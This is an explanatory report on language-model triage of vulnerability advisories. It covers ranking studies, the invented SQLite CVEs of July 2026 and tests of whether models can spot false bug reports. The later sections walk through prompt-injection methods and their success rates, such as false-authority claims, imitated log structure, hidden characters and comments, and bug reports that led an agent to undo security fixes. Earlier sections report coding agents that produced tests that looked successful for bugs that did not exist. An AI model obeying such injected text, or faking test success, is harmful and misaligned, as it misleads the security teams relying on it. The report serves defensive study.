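EPSS has its own weaknesses, and combining it with other public evidence can improve on it considerably. *ThreatLens* (Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of choosing 20 flaws a week for analysts to review. It measured how many of the flaws that entered KEV within the next 30 days each method had chosen. Each method could use only evidence that was public at the time.

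| Ranking method | Future KEV flaws in the weekly top 20 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on structured data | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuned text-embedding model | 75.6% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 61.7% |
| EPSS alone | 24.7% |
| CVSS alone | 19.3% |
| Fixed rule combining the same kinds of evidence | 19.0% |

Logistic regression is a simple statistical method that gives each piece of evidence a weight. Here the evidence included the number of GitHub advisories, the number of public exploits, the EPSS and CVSS scores and the age of the flaw. The method still reached 77.3% without EPSS. In February 2026, it ranked a Microsoft SharePoint flaw ninth, 30 days before CISA added the flaw to KEV, while EPSS ranked it 166th.

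The more complex text model did slightly worse, which suggests that gathering the right evidence matters more than interpreting the prose. Motamedi Sedeh and colleagues didn't test a chat model, so their result is only indirect evidence about chat models.

All these percentages would probably be lower in practice. The researchers kept every flaw that was about to enter KEV but only a sample of the others, so a typical weekly list had 510 candidates instead of many thousands. KEV entries are also an imperfect stand-in for attacks, because the date CISA lists a flaw isn't the date exploitation began. Half the flaws in the study's KEV data entered the catalogue more than 639 days after publication.

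Some developers use language models elsewhere in triage but leave the ranking to fixed rules. *AgenticVM* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that drops flaws with a CVSS score below 7.0 and sorts the rest by severity level. KEV status can appear beside a result but doesn't affect its rank. The rules are easy to audit, but they would drop an actively exploited flaw that scored 6.5.

An AI system could provide another kind of evidence by trying to exploit a flaw in a test environment. In *FORGE* (2026), such attempts succeeded about equally often whether the EPSS score was high or low, so a successful test doesn't show that real attackers will exploit the flaw.

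### How much local information changes the list

Some scanner alerts concern code that the application never runs. In *CAPE*, Podder, Koscinski and Ray (2026) checked how often this happens in 30 open-source projects, many of them AI agent tools. They built each project and traced which code could run from any of the project's starting points. Of the 6,138 CVEs the scanner reported, 43.3% were in code the application could not reach.

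The share was 27% for projects written in Python and 53% for those in TypeScript or JavaScript, which tend to install many tools needed only while building the software. In one project, 530 of 696 reported CVEs were unreachable, and the researchers found no confirmed exploitable flaw among the other 166.

CAPE also checks whether the installed files contain the faulty lines or the fix, and how central the component is to the application. It combines these results with CVSS to rank the flaws, without using a language model. In the 29 projects with at least one confirmed exploitable flaw, the first such flaw was at position 3.4 on average in CAPE's ranking, compared with 16.9 when sorting by CVSS.

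That comparison favours CAPE, because Podder and colleagues defined "confirmed exploitable" using the same code evidence that CAPE uses for ranking. They had no independent judgements from analysts. The 43.3% figure is more informative, but tracing code in languages like Python and JavaScript can miss routes, so a few of the "unreachable" flaws may be reachable.

No published study appears to have given a language model reachability results like these and measured whether its ranking improved. CVE-LLM comes closest to a test with real asset data, but its inputs describe products as the manufacturer sells them, not how each hospital has connected them. Data on an asset's importance is harder to supply than data on code. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (2026) finds that existing frameworks identify relevant facts about an asset but don't give an AI system a reusable measure of its importance,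 so the hospital would still have to record that its scan server matters more than its canteen menu server.

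## Can a model tell a real advisory from an invented one?

Ranking flaws by urgency makes sense only if the flaws exist. In July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 security advisories. A security company judged that 54 of them were invented, but official databases had already rated some of them Critical.

A model often can't tell an invented advisory from a real one by reading the text alone. In a November 2025 test, GPT-5 identified 28% of invalid bug bounty reports from their text. In an April 2026 test, a system that could open the source code and run tests identified up to 96% of false reports, but it also rejected about a third of the real ones.

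### The SQLite advisories of July 2026

Many of the 55 advisories were about SQLite, a small database engine built into most phones and web browsers. The others covered an image library and an audio decoder. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) explains that anyone can request a CVE identifier through MITRE's public form and propose a CVSS score, with no real identity check. *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that MITRE and most other CNAs that handle third-party software trust requesters to have verified their own claims. These organizations often lack the money or equipment to check.

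The NVD, whose analysts now examine far fewer records than they once did, scored the SQLite flaws as high as 9.8, and CISA agreed. Events then moved quickly:

- **27 July:** Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, imported the description of one of the flaws, CVE-2026-51302, into its bug tracker. It later scored the flaw 10.0.
- **28 July:** Petr Khartskhaev, who handles the SQLite package for Fedora Linux, closed a ticket about another of the flaws less than five hours after it opened. Khartskhaev's comment in *Bug 2507902* (Nair, 2026) calls that CVE and a third one "completely bogus reports".
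- **29 July:** SQLite's lead developer warned users about the records in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026).
- **30 July:** JFrog, the security company where Berger works, published its findings. Red Hat had by then lowered its score for CVE-2026-51302 to 7.6, which still treated the flaw as real.
- **31 July:** MITRE rejected the whole batch. It never contacted SQLite's developers, according to Hipp.

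JFrog sells software security products, and its post shows detailed checks for only six of the 55 advisories. But Khartskhaev independently reached the same conclusion about one of those six, and Red Hat analyzed another and found that its own products were not affected. JFrog found a real bug in the 55th advisory, so MITRE may have rejected one genuine flaw along with the rest.

Corrections don't always replace the original claim. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51300* page now includes a statement that SQLite's developers consider the flaw fictitious, but the page still begins "A flaw was found in SQLite". A model that receives only the description field would miss the correction.

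### How JFrog checked one entry

Red Hat's *Bug 2507543 (CVE-2026-51302)* (2026) preserves the description that a model would have had to judge. It describes a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. In SQLite 3.41, the function `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg` supposedly releases a register that another function, `exprComputeOperands`, keeps using. A remote attacker could then use a malicious database query to crash the system, read sensitive information or possibly run code.

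Berger checked this in four ways:

1. **Does the code exist?** The official source code for SQLite 3.41.0 contains no function called `exprComputeOperands`. The developers added it in mid-2025.
2. **Could the flaw work as described?** A register in SQLite is a numbered slot for a temporary value. `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg` only puts the slot's number back on a list for reuse. It doesn't release any memory, so it can't cause a use-after-free.
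3. **Does the test input trigger it?** JFrog compiled SQLite in an isolated environment with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. The query from the advisory finished normally.
4. **Has the developer confirmed it?** SQLite's official list of vulnerabilities didn't include the flaw.

The second check is the most convincing. A missing function shows that an advisory is wrong about the version, but the flaw could still exist in another. The line numbers cited in the other two CVEs didn't match version 3.41 but did match the latest release, so Khartskhaev also read the newer code and found no error there.

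A failed test can also leave open whether the flaw is real. For three of the six advisories that JFrog describes in detail, the test input was malformed, so SQLite rejected it before reaching the code in question. Those failures discredit the advisories' evidence, but someone still had to read the code to check for the flaws.

JFrog also ran the advisories through GPTZero, a tool for detecting AI-written text, and it flagged them. Such a flag is weak evidence that a flaw is invented, because good reports can involve AI too. By April 2026, almost every security report curl received involved AI, and most were of very high quality, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post by curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg.

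### Judging from the text alone

A model scoring CVE-2026-51302 from its description has to take the description as true. A score of 9.8 is then reasonable, because the text describes a remote attack that could give full control. That answer would have been correct on a severity benchmark that used the NVD's score.

Looking up the identifier wouldn't have helped either, because MITRE had issued it. A lookup does help with the simpler problem of invented identifiers. When Abdullah and colleagues gave ChatGPT invented CVE identifiers in 2025, it flagged none of them, but a search of the CVE list would have caught those that MITRE had never issued.

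Berger recommends looking for other warning signs, such as no mention on the developer's site, no link to a code change, and missing or contradictory product details. A model with web access could check all of these, but real advisories can have the same gaps. A participant in the forum thread Hipp started says MITRE often enters "n/a" for the affected product in its own records.

A lookup can also fail when the report describes a real flaw that has already been fixed. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes how a model could learn of an old flaw from the code change that quietly fixed it, then present it as a new discovery. If nobody published an advisory for the original flaw, the lookup would find no match.

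#### A test on bug bounty reports

The largest test of text-only judgement used 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek to label each report valid or invalid, and trained the much smaller RoBERTa to do the same. They then gave GPT-5 extra context when it labelled one category, reports of information disclosure. One version added the vendor's list of products covered by its bug bounty, and another added similar past reports, with the reasons reviewers had rejected the invalid ones.

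| Method | Invalid reports caught | Valid reports wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **All categories** | | |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek | 43.9% | 15.4% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 42.5% | 4.4% |
| **Information disclosure only** | | |
| GPT-5 | 29.3% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 with product list | 33.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 with past reports | 85.6% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 with both | 86.3% | 20.9% |

GPT-5 labelled 82% of all reports correctly, but accepting every report would have been right about 86% of the time. Two-thirds of the reports it rejected were valid.

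Most of the public reports were valid, which is unusual. At curl, only about 15% of reports in spring 2026 described a confirmed vulnerability. If GPT-5 made errors at the same rates on 1,000 reports with that mix, it would accept 753, of which 616 would be invalid. Given past reports for comparison, it would accept about 256, of which 122 would be invalid, and would wrongly reject 16 of the 150 valid reports. This assumes that the result for one category holds for all of them, which nobody has tested.

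"Invalid" also covers much more than invented reports, including true findings that the vendor considered harmless or outside the scope of its programme. Past decisions may therefore mainly have taught GPT-5 what reviewers don't reward. The reviewers were also not entirely consistent. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes, and in 60% of them the reporter with the higher reputation got the better result.

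#### Why good writing is a poor guide

Before language models, a detailed and well-organised report suggested that someone had put work into it. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, covering ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. They found signs of AI use in 3,000 of them. About 51% of those had highly complete information, compared with 34% of the rest. But among reports from the same project and quarter, maintainers were about equally likely to confirm those with signs of AI use and those without.

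Reports were more likely to be valid if AI had helped to reproduce the bug, but not if it had only helped with the writing. The evidence still needed checking, because maintainers rejected 24% of the AI-generated test cases they evaluated, compared with 5% of others.

### Opening the source code

Hipp wrote on 29 July that SUSE, another Linux company, had run "many" of the SQLite records through Claude, which labelled them "fabricated". That was correct, at least for the records other people had examined. But Hipp was reporting second-hand, and he didn't say how many records SUSE tried, which version of Claude it used, what it asked or whether Claude could open the source code. He also didn't mention any real advisories for comparison, and without them, a model that called every SQLite advisory fabricated would have appeared almost always right that week.

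Hipp advised readers to assume that new SQLite CVEs were probably fake. It would be dangerous for a model to adopt that as a lasting rule. Voss notes on a personal blog that SQLite's developers spent much of 2026 fixing real bugs found with AI, including most of the bugs fixed in version 3.53.4.

#### Real and false reports side by side

A better test needs both real and false reports. In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 96 bug reports of each kind about seven large programs, including SQLite and Firefox. For each report, they gave an AI agent the program's source code and a working copy, and the agent had to either write a test that triggered the bug or answer that this was impossible.

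The researchers compared two ordinary coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with AnyPoC, their own system built on the same models. AnyPoC splits the job between several agents. The first checks the report's claims against the code, the second writes and runs a test, and the third repeats the test in a fresh environment without seeing the second agent's reasoning.

| System | False reports rejected | Real bugs shown by a valid test | Real reports rejected |
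|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.5) | 4% | 45% | 2% |
| AnyPoC (Opus 4.5) | 85% | 65% | 29% |
| Codex (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 15% | 49% | 9% |
| AnyPoC (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 96% | 64% | 34% |

Access to the source code was not enough for the ordinary agents to tell real advisories from invented ones. They nearly always produced something that looked like a successful test, even when there was no bug. Some invalid tests were separate programs that imitated the software without running the code in question. Asking the agents for a test may have encouraged this, and they might have rejected more reports if asked only whether the bug existed.

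AnyPoC rejected many reports of real bugs as well as false ones. When outside users had reported real bugs, it rejected 40% of the reports with Opus 4.5 and 44% with GPT-5.2-Codex. It did better on real bugs from the researchers' own AI bug-finder, but AnyPoC had helped identify those bugs, so the outside reports are the fairer test. The researchers also drew half of the false reports from AnyPoC's earlier rejections. This probably didn't inflate the result much, because AnyPoC rejected about as many of the false reports from outside users.

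Zhao and colleagues don't treat a failure to produce a test as proof that a reported bug isn't real. Some bugs need unusual hardware, precise timing or a complicated setup to reproduce. A team that closed every report its agent couldn't reproduce would risk dismissing real bugs. Newer models may be able to reproduce more of them.

#### More reviewers and automatic checks

Adding more AI reviewers doesn't necessarily help if none of them runs the code. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 agents that unanimously endorsed a report of a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, even though some had been told to argue against it. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

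Practical tests can mislead too. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined published systems in which AI agents reproduce known flaws. Many of these systems decide automatically whether an attack has worked, for example by looking for a crash or a success message. In one set of comparisons, these checks correctly classified 60% of real successes and only 45% of failures. Labelling a random 60% of attempts as successful would have done almost as well. In 58 of 102 cases, the CVE identifier in the test script didn't match the flaw the script was supposed to test.

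A crash is therefore useful evidence only if someone confirms that the reported flaw caused it. The test must also run in isolation, because both the code and the report come from a stranger, who may have hidden instructions for the model in the text.

### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

Invented flaws were a serious problem for curl in 2025. That July, Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of submissions were "AI slop", low-quality machine-written reports. Only about 5% of the year's submissions had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. By April, 15% to 16% of reports were genuine and slop was no longer a problem.

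Ending the payments probably discouraged careless reporters, but AI tools were also improving. In Liu and colleagues' data, the confirmed share of AI-involved reports rose by about 5 percentage points a quarter, counting only reports that maintainers had decided on. The undecided share also grew, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026.

A newer problem is that AI tools find real bugs but wrongly report them as vulnerabilities. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws, reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs at all. The fix suggested in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

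A check of whether the code misbehaves would have passed 41 of those 45 reports. Whether a bug is also a vulnerability depends on what an attacker could gain from it and on the project's rules. curl had recently raised its threshold for Low severity, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

Elastic, a software company, had to write many such rules into the Claude-based system that it uses on bug bounty reports. For example, some of its products fetch web addresses on request, which looks like a flaw to a model that hasn't been told the feature is intentional. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* reports that the system matched human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports. An agreement rate like this can hide wrongly rejected flaws, especially when most reports are invalid. When Elastic tested the system on its full history of more than 3,300 reports, it found that the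 system had rejected cross-site scripting reports too readily and missed real cases.

One safeguard is to let the model leave a report undecided. HackerOne says its AI agent can mark a report as needing further review. Splunk, which makes security monitoring software, requires positive proof before its system can call a report false. If the proof is missing or contradictory, the report stays open. Under that rule, the check of `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg` would have been enough to dismiss CVE-2026-51302, but a failed test on its own would not have been.

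## How can text inside an advisory steer the model that reads it?

An advisory can mislead a model even if the flaw it describes is real. Anyone who can write part of the text can add a sentence that the model treats as an instruction, such as an order to rate the flaw as minor. Security researchers call this prompt injection. No published test appears to have measured how often it works on CVE records or advisories.

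The closest evidence comes from studies of security logs. In a May 2026 study, injected text made GPT-4o mini label up to 68% of malicious log entries harmless and corrupted up to 96% of its summaries. In a November 2026 study, two newer models ignored nearly all fixed commands, but an attacker who could keep trying still misled them with plausible false explanations.

### Instructions and data in one stream

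To have a model triage an advisory, a team's software assembles one text that begins with the team's instructions, such as to rate the severity and list the affected versions. The advisory comes next, perhaps followed by pages fetched from its links. The model processes all of this as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and any of them can influence the answer.

The software can mark instructions and data with special tokens. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a well-written library prevents outside text from forging these tokens. But an attacker can still imitate them in ordinary characters, or add a fake answer that looks like the model's own. Even the genuine markers are only tokens in the sequence. Training teaches the model to follow the team's instructions and ignore any in the data, but nothing guarantees that it will.

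SQL injection is a similar problem, in which an attacker types a database command into a form on a website and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data. Language models have no equivalent protection, because they interpret the instructions and the advisory in the same way. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces the CWE list's entry for software with this weakness, CWE-1427.

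Advisories are a difficult case because they are supposed to contain instructions. A vendor may tell administrators to install version 4.2 or switch off a feature, and a good summary must include that. The model therefore has to report instructions meant for administrators without obeying any meant for itself. Some advisories also quote attack text as evidence.

### Which parts an outsider can write

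*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that to steer a model, an attacker only needs to place text where the model will read it. Advisories have several such places, and an attacker can use them without access to the team's software.

| What the model reads | Who can write it | What limits an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the CVE record | Whoever requests the identifier | The CNA can reject the request, but often can't check the claims |
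| Proposed CVSS score | Whoever requests the identifier | CISA or an NVD analyst may choose a different score |
| Linked pages | The owner of each page and, on some sites, anyone who comments | Very little, because a page can change after the CNA accepts the record |
| Proof of concept | The finder, or anyone who publishes code for the flaw | Often nothing until someone reads or runs the code |
| Bug bounty report | The finder | Reviewers at the platform and the vendor |
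| KEV status and EPSS score | CISA and FIRST | Outsiders can't edit them |
| List of the organisation's machines | The organisation | Outsiders can't normally edit it |

Bug bounty reports are the most exposed because the finder writes the whole report, as Feng and colleagues describe. The Next Web points out that a CVE record can now be requested and published without anyone being required to reproduce the flaw.

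A model that searches for more information is exposed to text from more outsiders. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) lists the public sources that AI security agents often rely on, including collections of exploit code, discussion threads, blogs and community advisories. Text also spreads from one source to another, as when Red Hat imported the description of an invented SQLite flaw. A single injected sentence could therefore reach models at many organisations. *AuthRank* (2025) warns of the same effect in shared threat-intelligence feeds, where an attacker could plant misleading vulnerability data or bad advice on fixes.

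The person who approves a text may not see everything the model reads. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes a researcher who hid instructions in a comment on GitHub. The page didn't display the comment, but GitHub's Copilot agent read the underlying text and followed the instructions.

### What an attacker could gain

A higher severity rating can mean a larger bug bounty. In February 2024, a researcher showed that invisible characters in a vulnerability report could manipulate Hai, HackerOne's AI assistant. According to Gray Swan, the characters contained an instruction to call the flaw critical and recommend a top payment, and Hai followed it. This is the closest published case to an attack on advisory triage, but it doesn't show how often such an attack would work. HackerOne says a user has to approve any severity change that Hai suggests,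 so manipulating Hai would not be enough to change a rating.

A vendor that wants its flaw to look minor, or an intruder who wants machines to stay unpatched, could benefit from a lower rating. The vendor may not need to inject an instruction. *VLAI* (2025), which presents a classifier that predicts severity from descriptions, warns that leaving out a phrase such as "remote code execution" could lower the rating. Influencing the rating is harder for an intruder, who usually doesn't write the advisory and would need to get text into a linked page, a comment or a published proof of concept.

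Injected text could also corrupt the model's summary so that staff miss the important part, or make the model recommend a "fix" that weakens the software. If the model can use tools, the text might make it run a command. Chen and colleagues cite an incident in which a coding agent read a malicious title on a GitHub issue and ran the attacker's code. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster for the hacker conference DEF CON 34, adds that injected text could send the model on a pointless investigation or stop it from reaching any conclusion.

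Outside the laboratory, attackers have tried to steer security tools with embedded instructions. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) describes malware from June 2025 that contained an instruction to report it as clean. The security company Check Point found that the instruction failed on every model the company tested.

### Tests on security logs

A log is a record of events on a system, such as requests to a web server. Much of it is text that outsiders sent, including the addresses they requested and the usernames they tried. An attacker can therefore put an injection in the same request as the attack, and a model that helps analysts sort the log will read both.

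#### GPT-4o mini, May 2026

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, gave GPT-4o mini artificial log entries and added injected text to the malicious ones. They tried four kinds of text:

- a direct command to disregard earlier instructions
- a false claim to speak for the security team, with the message that the entry was approved
- an imitation of the end of the log, followed by a fake verdict
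- a command made to look like encoded data

The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Each combination of text, task and defence covered 120 malicious entries. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, first with a plain prompt and then with the defence that worked best on average.

| Injected text | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
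| False authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitated structure | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Fake encoding | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Direct commands probably failed because developers have trained models to resist them. Imitated structure was most effective against summaries, where the model has to decide what to mention. In one case, the model described an obvious SQL injection attempt as routine traffic. Most of the corrupted summaries played down or omitted the attack without labelling the entry harmless, so software that looked only for a false label would have missed them.

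Pandey and Bhujang tried three defences. The first put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data, which lowered the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. The second also removed suspicious phrases, which lowered the rate to 13.2%. The third kept the tags and limited the output to a few fixed labels or sentences, without removing phrases, which lowered the rate to 11.8%.

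These averages include the two kinds of text that rarely or never worked. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from about 51% to 24%. The defence that worked best on average did not work best against every attack. False authority suppressed 15% of malicious labels with tags alone but 33% with the limited output. A fixed list of answers prevents strange output, but a misled model can still choose the wrong answer from the list.

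#### Two Gemini models, November 2026

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the stronger Gemini 4 on a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The models decided whether to close each alert or pass it to an analyst. They received up to 25 related events and details of the people and devices involved, with an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data.

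Canale first inserted fixed text, such as commands to classify the event as harmless or disable alerts, and fake tool calls. Such text reached Flash-lite in 13 cases and Gemini 4 in seven, but neither model closed a case because of it. Canale then put the text in every field the attacker could write to. This led Flash-lite to close one case but keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. It did not lead Gemini 4 to close any, and that model treated the injected cases as more suspicious.

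Canale calls this a weak test because a real attacker can change the text after a failure. In a second test, Canale also used flash-lite as the attacker. The model wrote the injected text, received only the verdict as feedback, and tried again.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any injected text | 19 | 4 |
| Share of the rest closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
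| After four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| After eight attempts | 56% | Not tested |

The successful texts were cover stories rather than instructions. One presented a malicious program as a debugging tool approved for an urgent repair, and another made a command look like a routine health check. Telling the model to treat the fields as data doesn't help here, because it can do so and still rely on false information.

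A rule that let the model close only lower-risk alerts, and only when it reported at least 90% confidence, cut the final figures to 30% for flash-lite and 8% for Gemini 4. More than 80% of the attempts also led the model to classify the case as malicious, so an attacker experimenting on a live system would risk drawing attention.

In a complete detection system with Gemini 4 as the last stage, the same kind of attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but each attack had also triggered an alert that the attacker couldn't influence. A KEV entry could provide a similar safeguard in advisory triage if the software checks KEV directly instead of relying on the model's account of the advisory.

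#### Why the results differ

The two studies' findings are more similar than their headline figures. Canale's fixed texts were mostly commands, and direct commands also did badly against GPT-4o mini. The false claims of authority that worked in the May study resemble the cover stories that worked in the November study.

The prompts explain part of the remaining gap. GPT-4o mini's 68% came from a plain prompt, and the figure fell to 15% once the prompt identified the fields as untrusted. Canale's prompt always included such a warning and gave the models much more evidence about each case. Canale also measured only the decision to close an alert, whereas GPT-4o mini's worst results were on summaries.

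The newer models may be harder to manipulate as well, but neither study ran the same attacks on old and new models. Canale's samples were also small. Even if the fixed text had a 15% chance of working on Gemini 4 in each case, it would fail in all seven about a third of the time.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much higher success rates in a third log study, *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. In July 2026, they tested three commercial models with attacks meant to hide activity, raise false alarms, leak information or take over the output. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average before the researchers added defences. When they split the injected text across several log entries to get past filters, it still worked 76.4% of the time. An attacker could similarly split text between an advisory and the pages it links to.

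By contrast, the security company Eye Security could not reliably get the AI agent OpenClaw to follow instructions injected into its logs. The agent warned its user about the injection instead. Results from logs vary too much for any single success rate to be a safe estimate for advisories.

#### How far logs resemble advisories

In both cases, the model reads strangers' text alongside the team's instructions and does similar jobs: labelling, summarising and recommending a response. Imitated structure has worked against summaries, so it is a concern for advisories too.

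False authority might work even better in an advisory than in a log. A note from the security team looks out of place in a log's username field, but a vendor is an authority on its own product. If an advisory states that an attacker needs an administrator's account, the model is supposed to use that when scoring the flaw, and a false statement would look exactly the same as a true one.

Other differences make advisories harder to attack. Anyone can write to a web server's log by sending a request, but a CVE record has to go through a CNA. A published advisory also has many readers, and one of them may notice the injected text and report it. Canale's attacker could see the model's verdict after each attempt, but an outsider rarely learns how a hospital ranked an advisory. The outsider could still test attempts on a commercial model, and bug bounty reporters usually learn the outcome of their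 report.

An intruder wants log entries to look harmless, and both log studies tested mainly for that, whereas people who submit vulnerability reports more often want a high rating. Models already tend to overrate these reports, so raising a rating with inserted text might be easier than lowering one, but the log studies didn't measure this.

### Injected text in ranking tasks

A team might give a model several advisories at once and ask which is most urgent. Text in one advisory could then affect how the model ranks all the others. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with search results in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, asking the model which passage best answered a query.

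The researchers took a passage that the model had not chosen and added either a command to choose it or a new definition of relevance that favoured it. When GPT-4.1 mini picked the best of four passages, the command succeeded 97.5% of the time and the new definition almost 100%. When the model ranked all four, the new definition still moved the passage to the top 99.8% of the time.

Larger models in the same family were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow instructions better. But the study didn't include the leading models of late 2026, and Canale found the stronger Gemini 4 harder to mislead than flash-lite. Flan-T5, an older type of model with a different design, chose the injected passage only about 3% of the time, but it couldn't produce a usable ordered list.

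The attacks worked best on a collection of short documents, averaging about 50 words each, possibly because the injected text made up more of each document. Many CVE descriptions are about that length.

Yin and colleagues also measured how much injected text damages a full ranking, using a score on which 1 is perfect. They added the text to every irrelevant passage among the top 100. In the worst case, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.73 to 0.07, far below the 0.51 of a simple keyword search. That drop overstates the likely damage to a team's queue, because an attacker would rarely control so many of its advisories.

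If the model rated each advisory separately and ordinary software sorted the ratings, text injected into one advisory couldn't change the ratings of the others. It could still change the rating of its own advisory. Yin and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

### Harmful fixes and actions

Some teams have a coding agent write the fix for a reported flaw. A malicious report can do more harm than an invented CVE, which The Next Web warns might lead an agent to change working code to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

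In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) had a small open model write 51 misleading bug reports about five widely used Python projects. They gave the reports to SWE-agent, a program that used Claude Sonnet 4 to write code changes. In 46 cases, the resulting change did what the attacker wanted.

Fourteen of the reports complained that a past security fix had broken something and asked for its removal. The agent undid the fix in 13 cases. The projects' own tests failed after seven of the 14 changes, which would have alerted the maintainers, but showed no new failures after four. Bug reports normally ask for code changes, so these reports didn't need to disguise a command as data. Bad repair advice in an advisory could work in the same way.

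Generating a report cost less than a tenth of a cent on average, while processing one cost the agent's owner 87 cents. An attacker could therefore send many reports and wait for one to succeed.

Models that can run commands differ widely in how easily injected text controls them. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models that read cloud logs and carry out repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the injected command exactly as written, while Llama 3.3 70B did so 86.2% of the time. Telling the models not to carry out any fixes reduced the rate to 0% for most of them, but Llama still ran the command in 30% of trials.

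*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios closer to an advisory, including false claims that a vendor or security authority had approved an urgent change. The full set of attacks, which also included direct commands, led three small open models to choose an unsafe action 82.5% of the time. Warnings and other changes to the prompt lowered that rate to between 18% and 26%. A second check by a model that didn't see the injected text lowered it to 10%, and checking each action against trusted approval records blocked all 240 attacks.

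### Filtering and training

One defence is to filter out injected text before the model sees it. Software can remove invisible characters and hidden comments, which would probably have stopped the attacks on Hai and Copilot. Visible text is harder to filter. In the test by Przymus and colleagues, Meta's PromptGuard filters, which look for injected instructions, caught three of the 51 bug reports. Meta's LlamaGuard filters, which look for harmful content more generally, caught none. OpenAI's o4-mini caught 24 when asked whether a report looked suspicious. Most of the reports read like ordinary developer complaints, so there was little for a filter to detect.

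Karanjai and colleagues combined input filtering, a stronger prompt and output checks, which cut successful attacks by 90.4%. About 8.4% of attacks still succeeded. Filters like these might also remove legitimate text from advisories, because a vendor's repair instructions can look like commands to the model.

Another approach is to train the model itself to ignore instructions in data. Chen and colleagues started from the behaviour they wanted: if someone adds an injection to a text, the model should respond as though it weren't there. In symbols:

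P_target(answer | text with injection) = P_original(answer | text without injection)

Here, P is the probability that a model gives a particular answer. The researchers can calculate the right-hand side because they add the injections themselves and still have the clean text. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method, also trained models to prefer safe answers, but it penalised them for moving away from the original model's behaviour on injected text. That behaviour was insecure, so the penalty held back the improvement. SecPO instead compares the model with the original model's behaviour on clean text.

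Chen and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks, using an automated search to find effective injections for each example. They then tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents, and gave the attacker up to 800 attempts per task. The attacker succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Across nine benchmarks, the training did not noticeably reduce performance on tasks without an attack.

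This kind of training should help a model ignore instructions injected into an advisory, but it is less likely to protect against false claims about the flaw. The SecPO tests count an attack as successful only if the model carries out the attacker's task. A false statement that exploiting a flaw requires an administrator's account contains no task, so a model could ignore every injected instruction and still give the flaw too low a score. Catching that error requires checking the statement against something the attacker can't edit, such as the product's official source code.

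SecPO's definition of the problem also excludes cases where a model should follow some of the instructions in its data. A coding agent that applies an advisory's recommended fix has to follow such instructions, so it still needs a way to tell a good fix from a harmful one.

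## What is different when the advisory is about a language model?

Some advisories describe prompt injection flaws in products built on a language model, which are harder to score than most flaws. One from November 2026 has a published score of 3.7 (Low), but other defensible answers to three open questions would raise it to 9.0 (Critical). A legitimate advisory may also quote the text that triggers the flaw, which exposes the model triaging it to a working attack. Sometimes the flawed product is the triage tool itself. Vendors have also fixed some serious flaws in AI agents without publishing a CVE record or an advisory, so security teams had nothing to triage.

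### How these flaws enter the CVE list

The CWE list has had an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, since 2024. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model can't distinguish the data from the developer's instructions. GCVE listed only 29 records under it in November 2026.

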